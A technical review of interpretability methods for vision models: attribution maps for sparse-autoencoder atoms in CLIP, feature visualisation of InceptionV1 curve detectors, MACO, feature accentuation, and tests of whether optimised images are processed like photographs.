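Most of AttnLRP's lead over the older CP-LRP comes from the noise-reducing rule, and the new treatment of attention adds only 0.13. Users need to adjust a setting in the rule for vision transformers. These scores are for explaining class predictions, and the best method for that may not be the best for explaining an atom.

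### The insertion test

Han and colleagues checked their maps with an insertion test. They started with a blank image, added patches of the photograph in order of importance, and recorded how quickly the atom's activation returned. Suppose a photograph has only four patches, and the "Despair" atom has an activation of 10 when all of them are present:

| Patches inserted | Order by attribution | Activation | Order by activation map | Activation |
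|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pills | 2 | floor | 0 |
| 2 | face | 9 | wall | 0 |
| 3 | floor | 10 | pills | 3 |
| 4 | wall | 10 | face | 10 |

The activation averages 0.78 of its full value with the first order and 0.33 with the second. This average is a simple version of the area under the insertion curve, the measure Han and colleagues used.

In their experiment, attribution recovered the activation faster than the activation map did across the layers, and AttnLRP did best of the four methods. Attribution helped slightly even for atoms that are active on the object they stand for. The paper presents these results as a graph and doesn't give the number of images or atoms. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (Kim, Han and Kwak, 2026), a longer paper from the same group, reports that attribution "generally" outperforms activation maps, with integrated gradients close behind AttnLRP.

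A few squares on a blank canvas look unlike anything in CLIP's training data, so the atom may respond to their arrangement as well as their contents. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge this problem in tests that replace parts of an image. Starting both orders from the same canvas makes the comparison fairer, but the canvas may not affect them equally. For example, pills on a blank background look like a product photograph, but scattered pieces of floor don't resemble any familiar kind of image.

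Activation maps are also a weak baseline, since a background patch is unlikely to activate an atom for pills. An attribution map for a different atom in the same photograph would be a stronger one. If patches chosen from that map restored the "Despair" activation almost as quickly, the "Despair" attribution map would mostly be marking things that stand out.

Even a perfect result would show only that the chosen patches are enough to activate the atom. Testing whether they are necessary requires removing them from the complete photograph. In the longer paper, Kim and colleagues more cautiously call the evidence "attributional", where the earlier paper called it causal, and they describe the insertion test as a proxy.

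### How common non-local atoms are

To estimate how common non-local atoms are, Han and colleagues looked through the first 100 atoms in every layer of a large CLIP model and marked those whose strongest patches didn't match the effective receptive field. They found few before layer 9, all active only on the CLS token, which has no position. The share rose in later layers and peaked at about 14 per cent in layer 22.

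Fourteen atoms out of 100 is a small count, so even if the 100 were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 22 per cent. The sample probably wasn't random, because the researchers used Matryoshka SAEs, which usually put their most general atoms first. "Despair" is number 6,824, well outside the sample. An error in the attribution heatmap could also make an ordinary atom look non-local. Han and colleagues describe their labelling as subjective and suggest automating it in future work.

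The follow-up paper shows two atoms from this part of the dictionary in more detail. For atom 14 of layer 22, the strongest patches seem arbitrary, but the attribution maps mark three round objects in one photograph, two dogs and a person in another, and the digit 3 on a ball in a third. Kim and colleagues conclude that the atom stands for "three". Atom 69 of layer 20 fires in scenes with knights, and its maps concentrate on the metal of the armour. Kim and colleagues also apply the method to a CLS atom labelled "Green Image", whose maps mark green areas all over the scene.

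An activation map could not have helped with the first atom, because no single patch can show that there are three of something. A viewer who expects "three" can find three things in many photographs, so a better test would be to generate images with two, three and four copies of the same object, like the image pairs that Klotz and colleagues made for bird attributes.

### Whether the maps depend on the model

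An attribution map can look convincing because it follows the contours of the photograph. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether such maps depend on what the model has learned. They replaced an image classifier's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back toward the input. A map that explains the classifier should change completely.

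Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it passes them back through the network, produced almost the same map for a random network as for a trained one. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero as soon as the top layers were randomised, but only when the calculation kept the sign of each value. The outline of a bird was still visible in the map after several blocks of layers were randomised. Integrated gradients multiply the gradient by the difference between the image and the baseline, so the image itself shapes the map.

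Spilled pills on a plain floor have high contrast, so a map that partly copies the photograph would highlight them too. Han and colleagues report no randomisation test. AttnLRP also multiplies by the input at each linear layer, so it could have a similar weakness. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method it tested that leaves the gradients unmodified produces different maps when the model's weights are randomised. AttnLRP modifies the gradients, so that result doesn't cover it.

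Kim and colleagues also reduce AttnLRP's many values for each patch to one number, the length of the vector those values form. A length is never negative, so a patch that lowered the activation can look as bright as one that raised it. In the 2018 experiment, the signs in the integrated gradients map changed most clearly with the model.

A method that fails the randomisation test can still be useful. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome depends on the task and the data. The researchers combined several objects in one image and trained models to label only one of them. In this setup, Guided Backpropagation marked the relevant object and gave a visibly different map for a random network. Composite images would also work for atoms. A researcher could paste the pills and the frowning face into many scenes, separately and together, and compare the activations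 with the maps.

Another check applies only to relevance propagation. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that AttnLRP's rule for multiplication can give different relevance scores for the same function. In the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, the three numbers get relevance 6, 6 and 12 if the network first multiplies 2 by 3, but 12, 6 and 6 if it first multiplies 3 by 4. Setting any one of the numbers to zero reduces the result by 24, so all three matter equally.

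You et al. also compared relevance scores with the effect of removing one word at a time from the input to the language model BERT. The older CP-LRP matched these effects better than AttnLRP, mainly because of how it treats the middle and late layers. Non-local atoms are most common in late layers, so the choice between the two methods could matter for them, but nobody has shown that the BERT result carries over to CLIP.

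### Evidence from other models

The 2026 paper by Kim and colleagues uses the same CLIP encoder as the 2025 paper, so it isn't an independent replication. Ro and colleagues provide more independent evidence with an automatic test that needs no attribution. They take two overlapping crops of an image, one shifted by one patch horizontally and vertically. The patches in the overlap have identical pixels, but their positions in the grid and some of their surroundings differ. If an atom responds to a patch's contents, its activation map should move with them.

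They use the earth mover's distance to measure the mismatch, which is the least total movement that would turn one activation map into the other. They divide this distance by the diagonal of the crops' overlap and average the result over five images. Suppose an atom is active on one patch in the first crop, and in the second crop on a patch three columns to the right and four rows down. The distance is 5, and the diagonal of an overlap of 15 by 15 patches is about 21.2, so the score is about 0.24.

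Ro and colleagues tested the last layer of three CLIP models. Most atoms had low scores, but a separate group had high ones, and the researchers set each model's threshold between the two groups. The high group contained 29 per cent of the atoms in the smallest model, 15 per cent in the larger one and 32 per cent in a version of the larger model that takes bigger images. Han's study measured something different, so the 15 per cent here does not confirm Han's 14 per cent. An atom that always marks the background around an animal could have a stable map and a low score, even though the animal triggers it.

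The high-scoring atoms were much more active on outlier tokens than on others. In the larger model, their average activation was 172 on outliers and 2.7 elsewhere. Moving the crop changes which patches become outliers, which explains why these atoms' maps jump around.

These atoms also tended to have less consistent exemplars, unlike the clear concepts Han and colleagues describe. Some may have no simple name, whatever heatmap a researcher uses. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) found that, in DINOv2, SAEs trained only on outlier tokens or only on register tokens reproduced the vectors less accurately than SAEs trained on all tokens. The atoms therefore only partly describe the tokens where non-local information seems to collect.

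The masking experiment on DINOv2's Elsewhere atoms supports the basic finding in a second model with a different method. Gu and colleagues extended the tracing to DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, using gradients to link atoms for the CLS token to patches. But their benchmark for patch atoms leaves out any atom with more than 20 per cent of its activation on the background. This rule makes the remaining atoms easier to explain and would probably exclude both "Despair" and the Elsewhere atoms.

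An activation map can also miss part of an object for a reason unrelated to attention. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) shows maps for grass, ceilings and staircases with holes in them. It traces the holes to SAE training, which treats neighbouring patches as unrelated, so two patches of the same lawn can activate different atoms. Attribution could help distinguish the two problems. For a fragmented grass atom, it should still highlight the grass around the active patches, while for "Despair" it highlights another object.

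## Optimised images of curve detectors in InceptionV1

An attribution map shows which part of a photograph activated an atom, but not which property of that part matters. A map that highlights the rim of a clock could come from an atom for clocks, circles, or any curve that bends a certain way. Feature visualisation instead builds an image from scratch.

Researchers developed much of this method on InceptionV1, a convolutional classifier from 2014 with a well-studied set of neurons that respond to curves. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained SAEs on its early layers and reported curve detectors that were missing from the known set.

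### The known curve neurons

*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) studies ten neurons in layer mixed3b. Each neuron responds most strongly to curves in one orientation, and its response fades as the curve turns away from it. Colour and brightness have little effect on the response.

The researchers made optimised images for the curve detectors and always got curves, even when they set the program to produce varied images. They took this as evidence that the curve itself causes the activation. Exemplars couldn't have established this, because many of the photographs that most activated neuron 379 were of clocks.

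An optimised image shows only what activates a neuron most strongly, so the researchers also looked at photographs from the whole range of activations. One of them sorted more than 800 photographs by hand without seeing how strongly each had activated neuron 379. Photographs with clear or imperfect curves accounted for 55 per cent of the neuron's total activation across the data. Some of the remaining photographs contained faint curves that the labeller had missed.

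Finally, the researchers drew curves with known orientations and radii and measured the neurons' response to each. The best drawings activated the neurons up to 24 standard deviations more strongly than the average photograph did. The researchers say the ten neurons together cover all orientations, but their plot of the responses around a circle has two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom. They suggest that "double curve" neurons, which respond to curves in two orientations, help fill these gaps.

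### The atoms in the gaps

Gorton trained SAEs on five layers, using activations from ten positions in each ImageNet photograph. The sampling favoured positions with large activations, because most positions, such as those on plain backgrounds, produce small ones. InceptionV1 splits mixed3b into parallel branches with filters of different sizes, and Gorton used only the branch with 5 by 5 filters, where most of the curve neurons are. The dictionary had eight times as many atoms as the branch has neurons.

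Gorton chose exemplars by dividing each atom's activation range into ten equal intervals and picking photographs at random from each. The paper shows one atom per layer with these photographs and an optimised image, next to the most similar neuron. One atom responds to a gradual change in brightness, while the neuron closest to it responds to brightness changes in several directions, colour contrast and some striped textures. Another atom responds to boundaries in general, while its closest neuron responds more strongly to boundaries with fur on one side.

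The photographs and optimised images are good evidence that these particular atoms are easier to interpret than the neurons. Gorton presents them as examples and doesn't systematically compare atoms with neurons.

The claim about missing curve detectors is based on responses to drawn curves. To show that an atom fills a gap in the orientations covered by the known neurons, a researcher has to measure its response at many orientations and compare it with theirs. An optimised image shows a curve near the atom's preferred angle, but not how quickly the response falls on either side. Photographs rarely contain a clean curve at a known angle. When Gorton repeated the experiment with drawn curves, some atoms closely matched the known neurons and others responded most strongly to orientations in the gaps.

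Gorton also looked at a double curve neuron, number 359. The SAE represented it mainly with three atoms, one for each curve and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that this double curve atom was an error and trained two more SAEs with a heavier penalty on activations. In these, the maximum activation of the double curve atom fell, and those of the two single curve atoms rose. A heavier penalty tends to shrink activations, so the rise supports Gorton's suspicion better than the fall does.

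A response that peaks between two neurons' preferred orientations doesn't prove that the network uses a separate detector for that orientation. Suppose two neurons prefer curves at 0 and 40 degrees, and each has a response of 1 to its preferred angle, 0.7 to a curve 20 degrees away and 0.2 to a curve 40 degrees away. Their sum is 1.2 at 0 and 40 degrees but 1.4 at 20 degrees, so it looks like a detector for 20 degrees. Gorton's SAE found such directions without any information about angles, which makes the result more interesting. But the study did not change the atoms' activations to test whether later layers depend on them.

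Training the SAE on a single branch is another limitation. Gorton later trained an SAE on all the branches of mixed3b together, and no atom was confined to the 5 by 5 branch. The atoms most specialised to that branch had about 80 per cent of their positive weight there, and curve detectors were prominent among them. Using one branch therefore probably harmed the curve atoms less than others, but an SAE trained on one branch can still miss atoms spread over several.

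### From noise to an image

The basic method dates from 2009 and uses the same gradients as training. In training, a program changes the network's weights to improve its output. In feature visualisation, the weights stay fixed and the program changes the image:

1. Start with an image of random noise.
2. Run the image through the network and compute the activation of the chosen neuron or atom.
3. Use backpropagation to find the gradient of this activation with respect to every pixel.
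4. Change each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation.
5. Return to step 2 and repeat, often hundreds or thousands of times.

With f(x) for the activation produced by image x, *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives step 4 as:

x ← x + η ∂f(x)/∂x

η sets the size of the step. If the activation rises at a rate of 5 per unit of a pixel's brightness, and η is 0.01, the program brightens that pixel by 0.05. The procedure finds a local maximum, an image that no small change would improve, so different starting noise can lead to different images.

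Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) argue in *Feature Visualization* that optimising an image separates what causes an activation from what merely accompanies it. A collection of photographs may contain few strong curves apart from those in clocks and wheels, but optimisation can produce a curve without a clock. The image also depends on the exact network. Gorton found that a widely used copy of InceptionV1 handled one type of layer slightly differently from the original. This changed the model's behaviour significantly, so Gorton had to correct it before making any images.

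### What the program maximises

The activation in step 2 can be any number that the program can compute from the network. Let a be the activation vector at one position in the image. The main choices are:

- **For neuron k:** aₖ, the neuron's own coordinate.
- **For a direction v:** a · v, the sum of the products of their matching coordinates.
- **For SAE atom i:** ReLU((a − b) · wᵢ + cᵢ), the encoder's output, where wᵢ is the column of encoder weights for this atom.

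The two-number example from the first section shows how the choice affects the image. Its first atom was (1, 0), and the encoder detected it with weights (1, −0.75) and zero offsets. Suppose one image produces the vector (2.2, 1.6), which is one unit of the first atom plus two of the second, and another produces (3, 4), which is five units of the second atom alone.

If the program maximises the direction (1, 0), it selects the second image, which scores 3 against 2.2. If it maximises the encoder's output, it selects the first image, which scores 2.2 − 1.2 = 1 against 3 − 3 = 0. The direction objective can therefore produce a picture of the wrong atom when two atoms overlap. In this example, maximising the first neuron gives the same result as maximising the direction, because both use only the first coordinate.

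Atoms for neighbouring curve orientations may well overlap in this way. If they do, optimising an image for the encoder's output would steer it away from the neighbouring orientations, while optimising for the direction would allow them, so the two images could show slightly different curves. Gorton doesn't say which objective produced the published images.

When optimisation starts from random noise, the SAE atom being maximised is often inactive. ReLU then gives a gradient of zero, so the image never changes. Maximising the input to the ReLU instead can avoid this. In SAEs that keep only the largest activations, however, this input can rise while other atoms' inputs rise even more, so the finished image may not activate the chosen atom. Running the finished image through the complete SAE is therefore a useful check.

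Optimising the activation at a single position changes only the part of the image that can affect that activation. Optimising the total over all positions usually fills the image with repeated versions of the pattern. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert made most of their images this second way.

### Why the first results look like noise

Without further restrictions, the program usually produces a dense pattern of fine speckles that activates the neuron strongly but does not look like anything recognisable. This happens partly because the effects of many tiny changes add up. An image 224 pixels wide and high has 150,528 values, counting red, green and blue separately. Suppose that raising any one value by a full unit, from black to full brightness, would change the activation by only 0.001, up for some values and down for others. If the program shifts every value by 0.01 in the direction that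 raises the activation, the activation rises by 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.001, or about 1.5, although no pixel has changed noticeably. Shifts of the same size in random directions would mostly cancel out and typically change the activation by about 0.004.

Photographs almost never contain such a coordinated pattern, so training does little to make the network ignore it. These patterns seem closely related to adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes that make a classifier give a wrong answer. The network's design also contributes. Many layers skip positions or keep only the largest value in a small area, and Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert show that these operations leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient. They add that nobody fully understands why the fine patterns form.

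These images activate the neuron, as the optimisation requires, but they are little help in understanding how it responds to photographs. Every remedy therefore adds an assumption about what an image should look like.

An early way to remove speckles was to penalise differences between neighbouring pixels or to blur the image after every step. Both methods also weaken real edges, so a soft outline in the finished image could mean that the atom responds most strongly to soft outlines, or only that the smoothing softened a sharp one.

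### Waves, shifts and rotations

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert changed how the program stores the image. Any image is a sum of waves of light and dark, from broad ones that cross the whole picture to fine ones that alternate from one pixel to the next. A Fourier transform finds the strength and position of each wave. In a Fourier parameterisation, the program adjusts numbers that describe the waves instead of adjusting pixels, and scales these numbers so that broad waves grow more easily.

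Suppose each wave's strength in the image is wz, where w is a fixed scale and z is an adjustable number. If g is the gradient with respect to that strength, the gradient with respect to z is wg. One step with step size η changes z by ηwg and the strength by ηw²g. If w is 10 for a broad wave and 1 for a fine one, the same g makes the broad wave grow a hundred times as fast. The researchers used the Adam optimiser, which evens out the steps in z, so the ratio would be closer to ten. They also separated the colours, because red, green and blue values tend to rise and fall together in photographs.

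In principle, this doesn't change which images activate the neuron most, because the program could still build up fine waves if it ran for long enough. In practice, it changes which local maximum the program reaches. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert couldn't tell whether it only speeds up the search or also implicitly biases it towards smooth images.

They also transformed the image at random before each step, shifting it by up to 16 pixels, enlarging or shrinking it by up to 5 per cent, rotating it by up to 5 degrees and shifting it again by up to 8 pixels. The image then had to activate the neuron after many small changes. If a pattern alternates from one pixel to the next, a shift of one pixel swaps light and dark, so its effects at different steps tend to cancel, while a curve 50 pixels long stays nearly the same.

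This makes curves much easier to see, but it hides how sensitive the curve neurons are. Using their drawings, Cammarata and colleagues found that tiny changes in a curve's orientation or radius could change the response by several standard deviations. An image that has to activate the neuron even after random rotations will tend to avoid curves where the response is this sensitive, so it would make the detector look more reliable than it is.

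### Several images for one atom

The procedure normally produces one strong example, which may show only one of the things that activate a neuron. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert therefore optimised several images together and added a diversity term, which lowers the score when the images are similar.

To measure resemblance, they computed a Gram matrix for each image. Its entry for channels i and j is:

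Gᵢⱼ = Σ aᵢaⱼ, summed over all positions

A large entry in an image's Gram matrix means that two channels are often active in the same places. Each entry is a sum over all positions in the image, so moving an object across the image hardly changes the matrix. The diversity term is the negative sum of the cosine similarities between the Gram matrices of all pairs of images.

For one neuron, the ordinary image looked like the top of a dog's head, with two eyes and downward curves. Some of the varied images had no eyes and one had upward curves, so the researchers concluded that the neuron mainly responds to the texture of fur. The photographs supported this, and included a spoon with a similar colour and texture. For another neuron, the varied images showed cats, foxes and cars, a mix that a single image could easily have hidden.

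Optimising for variety can also add features unrelated to the neuron, commonly eyes. If one image out of four contains eyes, the viewer can't tell whether the neuron responds to them or the program added them to make the images differ. This is less of a problem for the curve neurons, since every varied image still showed a curve.

### Fixing the strength of every wave

These techniques work well on InceptionV1 but poorly on many newer networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) used the ordinary Fourier method to make images for all 1,000 class outputs of a vision transformer. On average, the images had far more of their contrast in fine waves than photographs do.

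Their method, MACO, gives the program no control over how strong each wave is. It fixes each wave's magnitude r at the average over ImageNet photographs and adjusts only its phase φ, which sets where the light and dark bands fall. The image is:

x = F⁻¹(r e^(iφ))

F⁻¹ turns the waves back into pixels. Changing the phase slides a wave along without making it stronger or weaker. To draw an edge, the program has to slide many waves until they change from dark to light at the same place. Fel, Boissin and colleagues kept the waves' strengths fixed because people recognise objects mainly from phase. Fine speckles also can't dominate the image, since the fine waves never get stronger than in an average photograph. MACO still adds random noise and takes random crops at each step, but it uses no other transformations.

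In tests on FlexiViT, a vision transformer, the researchers removed the parts of the method one after another. They measured how far the network's activations for the images were from its activations for real photographs of the same class, and how strongly the images activated the class output.

| Method | Distance from real photographs | Class output |
|---|---|---|
| MACO | 572 | 5.1 |
| Without the transparency mask | 618 | 5.1 |
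| Also without random crops | 680 | 8.2 |
| Also without random noise | 707 | 11.7 |
| Ordinary Fourier method | 673 | 3.2 |
| Ordinary Fourier method without transformations | 736 | 12.4 |

Removing the crops and the noise made the images less realistic but the response stronger. Natural-looking images therefore usually fall short of the strongest possible response. But the trade-off isn't fixed, because MACO's images were both more realistic and more activating than those from the ordinary Fourier method with its transformations.

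Six other classifiers also recognised MACO's images more often than those made by the ordinary Fourier method. For images optimised for a standard vision transformer, they identified the intended class in 48 to 84 per cent of MACO's images, depending on the classifier, against 25 to 62 per cent of the Fourier images. This suggests that MACO makes more recognisable pictures of a class, but it is a poor test of whether a picture reveals a peculiarity of one network, which the other classifiers wouldn't share. Fel, Boissin and colleagues similarly warn that an informative image may need to depart from the spectrum of natural photographs.

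A picture of regular stripes has most of its contrast in a few spatial frequencies, but MACO has to spread the contrast over all frequencies as an average photograph does. Its image for a stripe atom would therefore have other textures mixed in. A single curve on blank paper causes a similar problem, because MACO can't leave out the extra contrast. The transparency mask partly deals with this by fading out areas where the average size of the gradients over all steps was small, but the filler is still in the image that the network receives.

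### Pictures for NMF atoms

In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues made optimised images for groups of neurons, several years before SAEs became common in vision research. They used NMF to reduce the grid of activation vectors that one photograph produced in InceptionV1 to a handful of groups. Each group has a map of where it is active and a direction in activation space. They made an optimised image for each direction and used it as an icon next to the map. A viewer could see, for instance, that one group covered a dog's head and get an idea of what the network had detected there.

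The groups apply to a single photograph, so each new photograph needs a new run of NMF, and the new groups may not correspond to the old ones. CRAFT's dictionaries each cover a whole class, so their atoms are more reusable. Fel, Boissin and colleagues used MACO to make images for CRAFT's atoms in a ResNet50 and placed the images beside the crops on the Lens website.

An optimised image could help when the crops fit several names. If ten crops might show either ski pants or bulky fabric, an image of folds without legs would favour fabric. Fel, Boissin and colleagues hope that such images will reduce confirmation bias. However, their measurements covered only class outputs, and they didn't test whether the images change how people name an atom.

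### Starting from a photograph

An image made from noise may have little to do with the photograph that a researcher wants to explain. Hamblin and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Accentuation*, start from the photograph x₀ and exaggerate whatever activates the chosen neuron or direction v. Leaving out the random crops and noise that they also use, they maximise:

f(x) · v − λ‖g(x) − g(x₀)‖

Here f(x) is the activations of the layer that contains v, and g(x) is the activations of a layer chosen for comparing the two images. The penalty keeps the new image close to the photograph. Suppose a small edit raises the activation by 5 and creates a distance of 2, while a drastic edit raises it by 8 and creates a distance of 10. The drastic edit scores higher when λ = 0, but the small edit scores higher when λ = 1, because 5 − 2 = 3 and 8 − 10 = −2.

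The result also depends on the layer used to measure the distance. When Hamblin and colleagues compared pixels directly, the program added faint patterns all over the image. With a late layer, new objects appeared throughout the image. An early layer worked best, concentrating the changes on details already there.

The results can help explain the classifier's mistakes. The classifier had labelled one photograph of archery equipment a chain saw, and the exaggerated version made the orange-tipped arrows look like the saw's handle and the grey shafts like its blade. In the exaggerated version of another photograph, a curtain in a barber's shop looked like the side of a truck.

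Optimising a photograph can exaggerate details that the network hadn't found in it. Hamblin and colleagues optimised a picture of an iguana for the classes whose outputs the picture had suppressed most, including "school bus". The iguana acquired features of a bus, and a viewer could easily have concluded that the classifier had detected some in the original. A viewer could also overlook details that the network did find, because a photograph that already activates the atom as strongly as it can will hardly change.

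Hamblin and colleagues therefore add an attribution map as a mask, so that changes show only where the original photograph contributed to the activation. They scale the map using values from many photographs, because scaling each map separately would give even an irrelevant photograph a bright region, as happens with ICE's heatmaps. The mask reintroduces any errors in the attribution method, so the finished picture depends on the mask as well as the atom, the photograph and the penalty. They also examine how the network processes these images internally and whether the images help viewers.

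### Transformers and diffusion models

SAE atoms in vision transformers are still usually shown as photographs with heatmaps. *SALVE* (2025) uses heatmaps for a transformer's atoms and finds that the main atoms for "church" and "English springer" highlight the building and the dog. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) shows the most strongly activating patches instead of whole photographs, because atoms in early layers are often active in only one or a few patches. DinoVision is an exception because it shows modified photographs, which have the same advantages and risks as feature accentuation.

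Another approach uses a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step. *DEXTER* (2025) uses Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, to make pictures for the neurons and class outputs of a classifier. It uses the gradient of the classifier's activation to improve the prompt, which enters Stable Diffusion through CLIP's text encoder, rather than to adjust pixels. The same procedure should work for an SAE atom, since the SAE's encoder also provides a gradient.

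Pictures made with Stable Diffusion look realistic whatever the neuron responds to, because the model has learned what photographs look like. This could be a problem for curve neurons. Their ordinary optimised images have small lines at right angles to the curve. Cammarata and colleagues don't know why, but one of their hypotheses is that many real curves have such lines, like the spokes of a wheel or the marks around a clock face. A diffusion model might draw a clock, and the viewer couldn't tell whether the neuron responds to clocks or the model turned a curve with short lines into the nearest familiar object.

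*Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) studies SAE atoms inside diffusion models. The researchers optimise the compressed representation in which such a model works, called its latent space. The exemplars for their most striking example, atom 9984, have no visible theme, but its optimised images consistently have diagonal compositions, even with different starting noise and at different stages of denoising.

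The atom may represent a diagonal layout, which people can miss in exemplars because they tend to compare the objects in photographs and overlook the layout. Or diagonals may activate the atom strongly even though something else activates it in ordinary images. To find out, a researcher could adapt Gorton's use of drawn curves by giving the model pairs of images that differ only in the angle of their main lines and measuring whether the atom responds more to the diagonal ones.

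## Whether optimised images are processed like photographs

An optimised image is designed to activate its neuron or atom, but it may do so by a different route through the network than photographs do. Suppose a classifier's output for "cat" normally rises because earlier neurons respond to ears, whiskers and fur. If an optimised image raised the same output through neurons that cat photographs hardly activate, it would reveal little about how the network recognises cats.

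Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested whether InceptionV1, the classifier with the curve neurons, processes optimised images like photographs. They also proved a theorem about how much anyone can infer about a neuron from the image that activates it most.

### The path similarity test

Geirhos and colleagues needed units whose meaning they knew in advance, so they used the network's outputs, each of which corresponds to one ImageNet class. They picked ten classes at random and made ten optimised images for each with the method of Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert. They then recorded the activations in every layer for these images and for ImageNet photographs that the network classified correctly.

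For each layer, they calculated the average similarity of three kinds of pair:

- two photographs of the same class (r_same)
- two photographs of different classes (r_diff)
- an optimised image and a photograph of the same class (r_opt)

Similarity was measured with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if a layer's activations have the same order, from weakest to strongest, for both images, and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Because only the order counts, an overall difference in activation strength does not affect the correlation. This matters because optimised images usually activate their unit about ten times as strongly as photographs do, according to *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020).

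The researchers then rescaled the result for each layer:

score = (r_opt − r_diff) / (r_same − r_diff)

A score of 1 means that optimised images resemble photographs of their class as closely as those photographs resemble one another. A score of 0 means that optimised images resemble those photographs no more than photographs of other classes do. If a layer had correlations of 0.8 for photographs of the same class, 0.4 for photographs of different classes and 0.5 for the optimised images, its score would be (0.5 − 0.4)/(0.8 − 0.4) = 0.25. The researchers used a sample of the pairs because they estimated that comparing every pair of photographs from different classes would take about 1,800 years.

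The score stayed close to 0 through the first two thirds of InceptionV1. In many of these layers, a photograph of a cat was about as similar to an optimised image of a cat as to a photograph of a pizza. The score rose in the last third. Two other measures of similarity showed the same pattern.

The late rise is weaker evidence than it seems that the network processes optimised images like photographs. The program optimises the class output directly, so the activations have to become more like those for photographs of the class at some point before the output. Geirhos and colleagues point out that different paths through the network can lead to similar activations in a late layer. They don't consider it a problem if an optimised image differs from photographs in the earliest layers, which respond to edges and textures. But the score was also low in middle layers that earlier research had linked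 to parts of objects, where an image meant to explain how the network recognises cats ought to be processed like photographs of cats.

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation "does not explain how neural networks process natural images". Their experiment supports this for ten outputs of one network, using one method of making the images. They acknowledge that other networks might give different results.

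### Other reasons for a low score

To test whether optimised images are processed differently from photographs simply because they look unlike anything in the training data, Geirhos and colleagues recalculated the two baselines with photographs from two other collections. ImageNet-V2 has new photographs of the same classes, on which classifiers typically lose 10 to 15 per cent of their accuracy. NINCO has only photographs of objects outside ImageNet's classes. Even in these collections, the network processed two photographs of the same class much more similarly than it processed an optimised image and an ImageNet photograph, except in the last few layers.

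Unfamiliar subjects alone therefore don't explain the result, though an unfamiliar style still might. NINCO's pictures are ordinary photographs, with the edges, shadows and textures that InceptionV1 saw in training, so they don't test the effect of style. The researchers accept that optimised images may be much further from the training data than NINCO is. Pencil sketches of cats would be a useful comparison. If they also scored close to 0 in the middle layers, the test would partly be measuring style.

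The layout of the images may also matter, because the correlation compares them position by position. The largest layer has 802,816 values, one for each channel at each position. Photographs of cats often have one animal near the middle, whereas optimised images often repeat a pattern all over the frame, so an image covered in accurate cat ears could get a low score. Layout should matter less in late layers, which have a much coarser grid, and this might account for some of the rise.

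A high score would not prove that an image is a good explanation either. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to grass in a data set where every cow stands on grass. An optimised image of a realistic cow in a meadow would score highly, and a viewer would wrongly conclude that the unit detects cows.

### Images that stay closer to photographs

In *Feature Accentuation*, Hamblin and colleagues ran a version of the test on images made by exaggerating a photograph, using ordinary (Pearson) correlations averaged over all layers. Images optimised from noise again scored poorly, but the exaggerated photographs, which they call "supernatural", were more similar to photographs of their class than those photographs were to one another.

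Part of this success comes from starting with a photograph, whose path is natural by definition, and from the penalty on moving away from it. A moderate penalty worked best. With a very strong penalty, the images matched photographs of the class well in early layers but less well in late ones. With no penalty, they became more like ordinary feature visualisations.

There is also a simple statistical explanation for why an optimised image can be more similar to real photographs than they are to each other. Suppose each cat photograph's activations are the sum of a part shared by all cats and an unrelated part specific to that photograph, and that the two parts have equal variance. Two photographs then have a correlation of 1/2, while an image with only the shared part has a correlation of 1/√2, or about 0.71, with each photograph. The image is more similar to the photographs because it is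 more typical of cats than any of them, and exaggerating the features of a class could make an image more typical in this way.

The program in *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts an image until its activations in several layers have the same distribution as those of a set of reference photographs, instead of maximising the activation. It sorts the values of each channel before comparing them. Suppose a channel for eyes has the values 0, 0, 1 and 9 at four positions in a photograph, and 6, 7, 8 and 9 in an image covered with eyes. The average squared difference is (36 + 49 + 49 + 0)/4 = 33.5, which the program can greatly reduce by removing most of the eyes. Because the values are sorted, the position of the remaining eye doesn't affect the difference.

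Görgün and colleagues also checked whether a network assigns an image to the class it was optimised for. A ResNet50 did so for 21 per cent of the images made by the ordinary Fourier method, 29 per cent of MACO's and 99.9 per cent of VITAL's. An image can produce a high output for its intended class and still be assigned to another, because it may raise that class's output further. Photographs of five dog breeds formed five separate clusters in the penultimate layer. VITAL's images were in the clusters for their breeds, while the ordinary Fourier images for all five breeds were grouped together, away from every photograph.

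These results show that synthetic images need not fail in this way. However, VITAL would easily pass a path test because it explicitly copies the activations of photographs. Its images also depend on the reference photographs, so a misleading choice of photographs could make the images misleading too.

### What the test would require for atoms

There appears to be no published path test for dictionary atoms. *SALVE* already optimises suitable images for SAE atoms, and Görgün and colleagues can make them for the directions that CRAFT finds. Replacing the class labels would be harder than obtaining the images.

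A researcher could replace the photographs of the same class with photographs that strongly activate the atom, and those of other classes with photographs that don't activate it. The comparison would cover only the layers up to the one where the atom was learned. The test would have to exclude any photographs used as a starting point or reference in making the optimised image.

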